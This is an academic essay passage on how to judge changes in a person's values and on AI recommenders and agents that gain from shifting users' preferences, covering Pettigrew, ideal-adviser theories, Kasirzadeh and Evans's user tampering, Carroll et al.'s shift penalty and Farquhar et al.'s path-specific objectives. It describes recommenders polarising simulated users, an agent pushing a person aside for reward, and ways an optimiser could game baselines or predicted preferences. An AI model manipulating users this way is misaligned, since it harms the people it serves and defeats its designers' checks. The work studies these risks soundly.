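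The later self can also disapprove of growth. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Cheragh is deciding whether to write the novel she has had in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the finished book would disappoint her, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will regret not having written a book that would have met them. She would therefore disapprove of either choice afterward. A test based on later approval will tend to count against any education that makes people more critical.

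Requiring approval both before and after a change blocks the nudge to adopt, but it also blocks growth that people could not have wanted beforehand. Pettigrew shows that it can also allow a change for the worse. Another man values a life with a child at 128 and a life without one at 120. If he adopts, parenthood will lower the value he gives to both lives, to 12 with the child and 8 without. He prefers adopting both before and after, so the requirement allows a nudge towards it. But if he had stayed child-free, he would have been far more satisfied with his life, with only a slight regret.

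### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew turns his idea of deciding on behalf of all of a person's selves into a calculation. Each possible future contains several selves, and each of them places some value on the life they are in. The overall value of an outcome $o$ is the weighted sum

$$G(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o),$$

where $u_i(o)$ is the value that self $i$ places on that outcome in the history where it happens, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. A nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favour it both beforehand and afterwards.

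Suppose the first man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. Adopting scores $\tfrac{3}{4}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 128 = 38$. Staying child-free scores 12, because both selves in that future value it at 12. The nudge to adopt therefore passes when judged beforehand. It also passes when judged afterwards, as long as he still gives most weight to whichever self is present at the time. For the second man, the same weights give 99 for adopting and 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails, which is a plausible answer that the simpler test did not give.

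The answer about the first man depends on how much weight each of his selves gets. Staying child-free scores 12 whatever the weights. If his present self had 98% of the weight, adopting would score only 10.4 and the nudge would fail. The weighting has to be extreme only because Pettigrew set the later self's value for parenthood so high, at 128. If that value were 20, adopting would score 14 with equal weights and 11 with three-to-one weights in favor of the present self, so a modest change in the weights would reverse the verdict.

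Pettigrew sets some constraints on the weights but gives no formula for calculating them. People normally have to give every self some weight, because they are choosing for a whole person. They may ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, as a vegetarian may ignore the tastes of the meat-eater she used to be. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve extra weight, and so may a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly. Beyond that, people may give less weight to selves they don't recognise themselves in, but they don't have to.

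Applying the test to someone else requires knowing that person's weights. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what the person says, what they have chosen before, and how similar people choose. Often the person has never set any weights, and Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would set weights that favour it. He accepts that such evidence is hard to get.

Pettigrew considers the objection that a nudge violates someone's autonomy if it settles their goals for them, but the contented parent passes the test of reflective endorsement that many liberals use. His reason for this restriction is that the nudge comes from a government, or more generally from an actor with great power over the person's life. This reason is important for AI systems because a company whose assistant advises millions of people might well be such an actor.

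The weighted sum does not account for this concern about power, because none of the considerations Pettigrew lists for setting the weights is about how a self acquired its values. Loving jazz is not abhorrent, so Elsa's later self seems to have the same claim to be counted as Daniel's. If the two love jazz equally and started from similar values, the weighted sum treats their changes alike.

### The self one would be with full information

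All the judges so far are selves that the person has been or might become. Other philosophers have appealed to a hypothetical self that no one will ever become. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by having the person repeatedly and vividly call the relevant facts to mind. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive it.

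In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, rather than what the informed self would want for itself. A fully informed person would have no wish to look anything up, but it might be good for the actual, ignorant person to want to learn. In Railton's example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A version of him that understood his condition would want him to want clear fluids. This "ideal adviser" knows more than the traveller but advises him for the situation he is actually in.

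The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should extrapolate the volitions of all humanity in this way. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together, and then act where the answers agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends this goal only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, so it was never a specification for an ordinary assistant.

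An ideal adviser seems a better judge of value change than any of the person's actual selves. The adviser can approve of growth that the earlier self could not imagine, and the cult does not choose the adviser. But the test requires each person to have only one ideal adviser, and there may be many.

### Whether idealisation leads anywhere in particular

Learning about a way of life vividly enough to judge it can change the person who is learning. Suppose someone's taste for adventure is 0.5 on a scale where life on a family farm is at 0 and constant travel is at 1, and that vividly experiencing either life moves her halfway towards it. Travel takes her to 0.75 and the farm then brings her down to 0.375, so she ends up preferring the farm. In the opposite order, the farm takes her to 0.25 and travel brings her up to 0.625, so she ends up preferring travel. The model is invented, and real people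 may be less impressionable, but anyone who defends a single ideal adviser has to explain why the order would not matter or which order is correct.

The philosopher David Sobel criticised these theories in 1994, arguing that some experiences cannot be combined. Some people live a traditional religious life without ever having considered another, and that is part of what their life is like. A person who already knows what dozens of other lives are like cannot experience it that way. Sobel doubted that making her forget each life before she sampled the next, and then restoring all her memories together, would give her one stable point of view from which to compare them.

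Yudkowsky anticipated several endpoints and built his proposal around them. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable a volition is, "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it is to explain to the actual person. Cheragh's attitude to her novel is muddled, since she would regret either choice. As spread, muddle and distance increase, the AI should become more reluctant to act, and it should lose confidence in "do this" much faster than in "don't do that". If people's futures depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

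This reply is sensible for an AI that can wait. But when used to judge value change, it makes the test least informative about the largest changes. Different idealised versions of the man considering adoption might well reach different conclusions, and the test would then imply only that other people should leave the decision to him. An assistant he consults every day still has to answer him, and its answers may affect which future he chooses.

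The second objection is that an ideal adviser might be a poor judge of an ordinary life. Sobel suggested that someone with such vast knowledge and experience might see her actual self the way many people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and conclude that such a limited life was not worth living. Railton's version asks what the adviser would want for the actual person, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the adviser still brings her own attitudes to the question.

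Connie Rosati questioned the authority of the fully informed adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that one of her premises is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning everything might turn someone into a very different character, and it is unclear why a quiet, religious man, for example, should obey the wishes of the worldly person he would have become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports that Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so handle badly the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals for themselves are part of their motivations, so an adviser who starts from those motivations can take the ideals into account.

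Yudkowsky similarly would extrapolate Fred's volition only from the desires that Fred would want included. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the extrapolation would leave it out. That gives the adviser a better claim to speak for Fred. But if a cult had given Fred his hopes about what kind of person to become, the extrapolation would start from those hopes.

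A more modest defence is to treat the ideal adviser's opinion as evidence of what is good for someone, rather than as what makes it good. Disagreement among advisers would then be like disagreement among doctors, which is a problem but does not discredit medicine. This answers much of the objection about authority, but something other than the adviser's opinion must then make a value change acceptable, and the theory no longer explains what.

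### What each judge would invite an optimiser to do

Each of these tests would reward an optimiser for a different kind of misbehaviour.

If designers judge Alice's assistant by the values she held on the day she installed it, the assistant has an incentive to keep her values the same. They could avoid this by updating the record of her values every week, but then the assistant could change them gradually. Suppose she accepts any weekly change of up to 2 points on a 100-point scale. The assistant could move her from one end of the scale to the other in 50 weeks, and she would not have objected to any week's change the week before.

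If Alice judges the change after it has happened, the assistant still has its original reason to soothe her. Under the same rule, a writing tutor might get more approval by teaching students to admire their first drafts than by helping them see the faults in them.

A weighted sum favours changes that create intense preferences. In Pettigrew's first example with three-to-one weights, adopting scores higher if the later self values it at more than 24. Even with 98% of the weight on the present self, a later value above 208 is enough. As long as the later self has some fixed weight and there is no upper limit on how much it can value its life, a system can make a change score higher by making the person devoted enough to the new life. Capping the values would prevent this, but the system could still shift the weights, for example by persuading the man that he already recognises himself in the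 father he would become.

The idealised self raises a different problem, because nobody can ask it anything. Designers would have to train a model to predict what a fully informed Alice would say, and the assistant would be optimising for that model's predictions, including the mistaken ones. Yudkowsky notes that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's volition does not make it one, since the same name could be given to a procedure that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the movements of its leaves. A trained model's errors would be harder to spot, especially if the assistant also influenced Alice. The assistant could choose the order in which she learned about the farm and the travelling, lead her to the conclusion that the model had predicted, and cite her agreement as evidence that the prediction was right.

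## A recommender system penalised for shifting its users' preferences

Designers could measure a value change against a baseline of what would have happened without the system, instead of asking any of a person's selves to judge it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, applied this idea to recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. Before a company releases a recommender, their method predicts how it would shift users' preferences and lowers its score if the shift departs from a path that the designers consider safe.

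### Why a recommender gains from changing its users

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A platform may have thousands of videos on one subject and very few on another, and people with strong tastes tend to engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement (clicks, likes or viewing time) can therefore increase it by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Companies were increasingly training recommenders this way using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time.

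*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) had already used simulated users to demonstrate the problem. Its recommender chose 30 political posts for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The simulation also included a rule that posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden people's own views.

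For left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts to find out what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed left-wing posts to the user, who was now more partisan. For right-wing users, it learned the same strategy with left and right swapped. It didn't shift centrist users' preferences, because nothing it could show would make them easier to please.

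This can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the strong left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%. Showing 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average, while showing eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones would get $8 \times 0.1 + 22 \times 0.75 = 17.3$.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that it would not have made had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not affect later preferences. The definition does not require a view about which preferences are good, but that other world can only be simulated.

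Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that users polarise this way, so their simulation is not evidence that real users do. It does show that an optimiser may tamper with users even when it has little to gain. A crude policy that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks per post, did about as well as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their recommender several times, and it still converged on tampering.

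Carroll's team considered simply rewarding the system for the engagement that a fixed model of the user's original tastes predicts. But someone who developed an interest in politics independently would keep getting a feed chosen for a person without that interest. The team therefore tried to separate changes that the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

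The method represents a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and the features of an item as another list, $x$. Their product $x^\top u_t$ measures how engaging this user would find the item. At each step the recommender shows a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one.

Because the platform records clicks but not preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a rule connecting the two:

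$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the slate, $x_t$ is the item the user picks, $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate made up of items of type $x$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks the items that suit them best. The rule accounts for people clicking more on whatever the recommender shows them more often.

The researchers then train a neural network on past slates and clicks. The network estimates the user's next preferences, and the rule converts that estimate into a prediction of the next click. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded clicks, so the researchers don't have to ask users what they prefer. But the estimates depend on how accurate the assumed rule is, and different preferences can sometimes produce the same clicks. In the team's tests, a somewhat inaccurate rule had little effect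 on the estimates, but a less accurate one made them worse.

To predict the effect of an unreleased recommender, the researchers let it choose a slate, use the network to simulate the user's click, add both to the user's history, and repeat. Averaging many simulated histories gives the expected path of the user's preferences. An earlier recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, so a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later clicks. A third then simulates how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the first day.

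### Measuring the distance from a safe path

The designers next have to choose "safe shifts", meaning paths that they trust not to be especially harmful. The paper offers two. The first, which the authors call "very crude", keeps the user's initial preferences throughout. The second, which they call "natural preference shifts", is the path the user's preferences would take under a recommender that chose slates at random. The authors would have liked to know how preferences would develop in someone who could see and consider all the available content. Random slates are a practical substitute that at least prevents the recommender from steering.

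They define the distance between the path under a recommender and a safe path as

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the recommender's policy, $t$ is the step and $T$ is the last step. At step $t$, the user picks item $x_t^{\pi}$ from the recommender's slate. The user's preferences are $u_t^{\pi}$ under the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ on the safe path, and the subscript $0{:}T$ refers to the whole path. The symbol $\top$ indicates a dot product, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. $D$ scores each item twice, once by the user's preferences under the recommender and once by those they would have had on the safe path, and adds up the differences.

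$D$ adds up how much higher each recommended item scores by the user's current preferences than by the safe ones, so despite its name it does not measure how far apart the two sets of preferences are. In the paper's simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user's preferences are at 40° but would have been at 100° on the safe path. An item at 40° scores 1 by the current preferences and 0.5 by the safe ones, which adds 0.5 to $D$. An item at 70° is equally far from both, so it adds nothing, although the recommender has moved the user's preferences by 60°. An item at 100° adds −0.5. A recommender can therefore keep $D$ low by choosing items that suit both sets of preferences, without undoing the change.

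For training, the authors subtract both versions of $D$ from total engagement. Let $E_\pi$ be the total engagement judged by the preferences the recommender induced, and let $E_0$ and $E_{\text{rnd}}$ be the totals for the same items judged by the initial and random-feed preferences. With penalty weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the objective is

$$E_\pi - \nu_1(E_\pi - E_0) - \nu_2(E_\pi - E_{\text{rnd}}) = (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)E_\pi + \nu_1 E_0 + \nu_2 E_{\text{rnd}}.$$

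If both weights are one third, this is the sum of the three totals divided by three. The penalised recommender was trained with the three totals weighted equally, so its objective was to maximise their sum.

### What happened to the simulated users

The simulated users all started with preferences close to 130°. They tended to adopt preferences they expected their feed to satisfy, a pattern adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences, and they expected future feeds to resemble the recent one. The simulation made users choose more consistently near 80° and especially near 270°, so they were easier to please there. Under the random feed, preferences drifted mostly towards 80°.

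The researchers compared two kinds of recommender, each with and without the penalty. A "myopic" recommender maximised only the score at the current step, while a long-horizon one used reinforcement learning to maximise the total score. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories. The users' true dynamics were available for both training and scoring.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
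|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences to around 270°. Users engaged with what it showed them, but the negative scores mean that the same items would not have appealed to them under their initial preferences or under those they would have developed with a random feed. The myopic recommender had no incentive to change preferences but still pushed them the same way, though less strongly. Proposals to remove that incentive therefore may not prevent preference change.

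The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a company that sells advertising might not consider it slight.

The penalised recommender scored higher on the sum partly because it was trained to maximise it. The paper describes the sum as a better proxy for "true value" than any one of its parts, but the higher score shows that the training worked and is not separate evidence that users were better off. The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders is less circular, since neither was trained on the sum. The sum correctly ranked the more manipulative one lower, although the researchers had deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation.

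The table also shows a side effect of the formula. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, $D$ from the initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. The items it recommended suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones, and the objective rewarded this. For example, a listener who had moved on from pop to jazz would keep getting pop. This is a mild form of lock-in, even though the authors say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

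A real platform would not know its users' true dynamics, so the researchers repeated the training with the learned model of the users. Scored against the true dynamics, the penalised recommender still did much better, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it put the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that recommender look much safer than it was. The learned model was also trained on helpful data, since half of its training histories came from a recommender that showed the random feed 80% of the time.

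### Is a random feed a safe baseline?

A person's preferences can get worse without a recommender's influence. Suppose someone is developing a gambling addiction and would continue to do so with a random feed. A recommender that let the addiction develop would stay close to the safe path, while one that helped the person lose interest in gambling would be penalised. The same problem arises when someone is becoming prejudiced under the influence of friends. Using the person's initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem only if those preferences were good.

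A random feed is also different from no feed at all. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok to replace the personalised feed of 2 million users with random posts, leaving 6 million others as a control group. Kalra counted "toxic" posts, meaning those that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. On average, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer of them in a month. But among users who had previously seen very few, those with the random feed saw three more than the ten or so that the control group saw. The supposedly neutral feed exposed these people to hateful material that their usual feed had mostly kept away from them.

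Many also responded by leaving. Time on the platform fell by 35%, and the users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand reported spending more time on other apps. How their preferences change under a random feed therefore depends partly on what those other apps showed them.

The penalty also applies to good changes. If a recommender gradually introduces Daniel to jazz, and a random feed would have left him indifferent, his new love of jazz counts as a departure from the safe path. Suppose another recommender makes Elsa love jazz just as much by exploiting a compulsion. If Daniel and Elsa started with the same tastes and picked the same items, $D$ would be identical for both, because it does not depend on how the change came about.

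Carroll and colleagues reply that their list of safe shifts is deliberately conservative. They claim only that a recommender whose effects differ greatly from the safe ones deserves investigation, not that every other shift is bad. This is a good answer if people use $D$ to review recommenders before release, since a reviewer can look at Daniel's case and approve it. It is less convincing when $D$ is part of the training objective, because the optimiser avoids harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and nobody reviews the shifts it avoided. Designers could add more shifts to the safe list, perhaps by asking users how much influence they would accept, but they would first need a way to decide which shifts belong on it.

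An optimiser might also influence the baseline, because during training the system estimates each user's initial preferences from clicks on slates the recommender chose. The recommender could in principle choose slates that draw misleading clicks, so that the user appears to have had the preferences it induced all along. The paper does not report this happening, but a more capable optimiser would have more ways to do it.

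### What experiments on real platforms have found

In 2022 the authors noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Researchers have since run several large experiments on real users, mostly about politics.

Kalra's results suggest that users' tastes are hard to change. Users with the random feed shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share each one they saw. In a survey afterwards, their political attitudes were indistinguishable from the control group's, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of even five percentage points. Kalra concludes that what people do online depends mostly on the tastes they already have. The survey is better evidence for this than the economic model in the same paper, because the model assumes that preferences are fixed.

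Removing a personalised feed does not necessarily undo its effects, however. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted a combined measure of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on their views. This second group was about three times as large as the first, so a small sample does not explain the difference.

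Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, which likely explains the difference. But participants had originally chosen their own feeds, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

This finding supports the attempt by Carroll's team to reconstruct what would have happened from the first day. If a recommender's effects persist after it is removed, giving today's users a random feed does not reveal the preferences they would have had without it. The finding is also a reason for caution about Kalra's result, although the explanation cannot simply be the same, since users of the Indian platform typically do not follow one another.

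Rearranging a social media feed can change how people feel about their political opponents within a week. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week before the 2024 election. Moving hostile and antidemocratic political posts down the feed made people feel 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving more of them up made people feel 2.48 points colder. The researchers measured these effects just after the week ended, so we don't know how long they lasted. Neither change had a significant effect on engagement. This suggests that an engagement optimiser would gain little from making people more hostile in this way, though a larger study might find a small gain.

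It is also hard to tell whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in the users or in the recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign meant to promote social good made a platform more engaging, and the effect persisted after the campaign. The researchers attribute this largely to the recommender, which had learned from how people behaved during the campaign. Someone looking only at usage figures could easily have concluded that users' tastes had changed. The 2022 method tries to avoid this mistake by accounting for what was on each slate, but this works only if its rule for how people choose is accurate.

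All these experiments provide more direct evidence about opinions and behaviour than about values. X's algorithm changed views about current issues but had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's authors works, suggests that such deeper identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

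These studies also did not test whether training a recommender for long-term engagement causes it to make its users easier to satisfy, as happened in the simulations. A platform could test this by giving new users either a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then giving both groups the same feed and checking whether their tastes still differed. Platforms can already run experiments that are large enough. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers varied how prominently Netflix recommended different kinds of title to eight groups of about a million users each. That experiment lasted five weeks and measured how recommendations affect what people choose to watch. A test of lasting preference change would also have to follow the users after their recommendations returned to normal.

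## An agent trained to have no incentive to change preferences

Penalising preference shifts requires designers to say which shifts are safe. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid making that judgment. They train an agent on an objective that gives it nothing to gain from changing its user's preferences in any direction. The agent might still change them by accident. Farquhar et al. compare the agent to someone who does not intend an effect, rather than someone who tries to prevent it.

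### Delicate state

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of an agent's environment "delicate state" if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are one example. The paper calls the rest of the environment robust.

They give five reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no correct ranking of its possible values, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with political views. A correct ranking may exist, but we may not trust designers to describe it. Designers may know the right reward but be unable to enforce it. For instance, if the state is the mechanism that calculates the reward, an agent that altered it could also remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading program would profit from moving a market price.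 Finally, designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

Alice's values are subtle for the first two reasons, and perhaps the third. An assistant that changes what she cares about may also change whether she objects to the change.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

The method relies on causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decision can affect its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a recommender. Separate boxes represent the decision about which posts to show, the user's opinions after seeing them, and clicks, which are the reward. An arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. Other arrows run from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks.

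The second and third arrows form a path from the decision to the reward through the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if and only if such a path runs through that variable. The agent must be able to affect the variable, and the variable must affect the reward. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues explain the first condition with a chess program. The program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but that doesn't affect its moves if it can't cause the resignation.

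A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether one exists depends on the numbers. A reader commenting on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gave an example. A recommender chooses a sequence of five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. She has a 50% chance of clicking on any cat post. She has a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later panda post.

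Five cat posts earn $0.5 + 0.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$ clicks on average. Five panda posts earn $5 \times 0.4 = 2$, so an agent that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the agent still showed pandas but the user kept the opinions she would have had after seeing cats, she would click on each panda post with a probability of 40%, but the expected total would fall to $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$. This is less than cat posts earn, so showing pandas is the best strategy only because it changes the user's opinions.

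The formal definition makes the same comparison. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \text{obs}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \text{obs}].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, "obs" is what the agent observes before deciding, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$ while the actual decision still has its other effects. In the example, the two sides are 0.66 and 2.

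This is narrower than an influence incentive, because it exists only if the effect on preferences matters to the reward. Side effects don't count, even if every optimal policy produces them.

### Scoring actions by the preferences a default would have produced

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

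Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea. Their "path-specific objective" counts the effects that an action has on the reward through some paths and ignores its effects through others. The designers first choose a default action, $\bar a$, and work out how the delicate state $Z$ would develop after it. They then score each candidate action $a$ as if the delicate state had developed that way, while letting the action affect everything else as usual. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the score is

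$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}\right],$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that would have followed the default and $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow later.

Suppose the default is to show cats. The user would then have kept her original opinion of pandas, so the scores are as follows.

| Posts shown | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
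| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The ordinary objective selects pandas and the path-specific one selects cats. Nobody had to decide whether it is good to love pandas.

However, the designers had to choose the default. If they had chosen pandas, the calculation would have used the opinions that panda posts produce, so the panda sequence would have scored 2 again and won. An action that matches the default always gets its ordinary score, including any gain from changing the user. The default therefore has much the same role as the list of safe shifts in the recommender penalty.

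Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the delicate state. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how the state usually develops, or hold it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the agent would again have an incentive to change the state.

### The ice cream and the river

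Their first experiment shows how the agent behaves in a very small environment. The agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but the agent can use it only after pushing a person who is in the way into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. Farquhar and colleagues also compared the agents on a corrected reward, not used in training, that subtracts 11 points for the push. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1. The researchers acknowledge that a simple penalty would have worked here, and they intend the method for cases where nobody can write one.

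In a second version, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. After doing so, it took the short route, because it used the person's current position as its new starting point. It averaged 1.43 points on the original reward and 0.9 on the corrected one.

The researchers consider this flexibility an advantage, since an agent should respond to changes it did not seek. It also avoids the problem that Carroll's team saw in a fixed model of a user's original tastes. But it is worrying when the delicate state is a person's values, because a recommender that accidentally made someone a compulsive gambler could treat the compulsion as the new starting point and recommend casinos.

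### A simulated news site

The second experiment uses a simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender chooses an article to put at the top. Users who like that article become more likely to return, and all users who see it become somewhat more interested in its topic, whether or not they like it. This increase in interest reflects research suggesting that people find a claim more believable when they have seen it before.

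Krueger and colleagues asked when a learning system would exploit such effects. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learning algorithm can discover and act on it. With a myopic recommender, the incentive to change users can stay hidden because the benefits come later.

Krueger and colleagues found that a seemingly harmless change to training could reveal an incentive for learners to influence later steps. The change was population-based training, in which designers run several learners at once and periodically replace the worst performers with copies of the best. They tested it on a simple game in which cooperating lost a learner half a point immediately but earned it one point at the next step. The learners were trained to consider only the present step, and they almost never cooperated without population-based training.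 Large populations trained with it often did cooperate, because the copying favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

On the news site, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the site so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This "context swapping" worked well in the simple game but did not reduce the changes on the news site.

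Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with users' interests as the delicate state. They excluded loyalty to the site, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn it through good service. They then changed the score used to decide which recommenders to copy, judging each one by the interests users would have had under a default.

They tried a fixed default that kept users' initial interests, a policy of recommending articles at random, and a rule that each user's interest in their favourite topic would grow slightly. All three slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount, though the random policy did slightly better. Accuracy was about the same as without the intervention, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as the researchers had wanted. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

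But the drift did not stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, whether or not it had an incentive to change users' preferences, because it kept showing them the topics they already liked.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that the incentive contributed to the drift, but it doesn't show that removing the incentive made users better off. Farquhar and colleagues could not use a corrected reward this time because they did not know what the users' preferences ought to be. A method that avoids ranking preferences doesn't give its designers a measure of whether the remaining changes are good.

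### Influence without an incentive

The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

A small change to the panda example shows what happens without stability. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of clicking on a first panda post. Even if her opinions stayed the same, five panda posts would earn about 1.38 clicks, more than the 0.97 from cats. The path-specific agent now shows her pandas because she already likes them, and this has a 60% chance of making her obsessed. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalise them.

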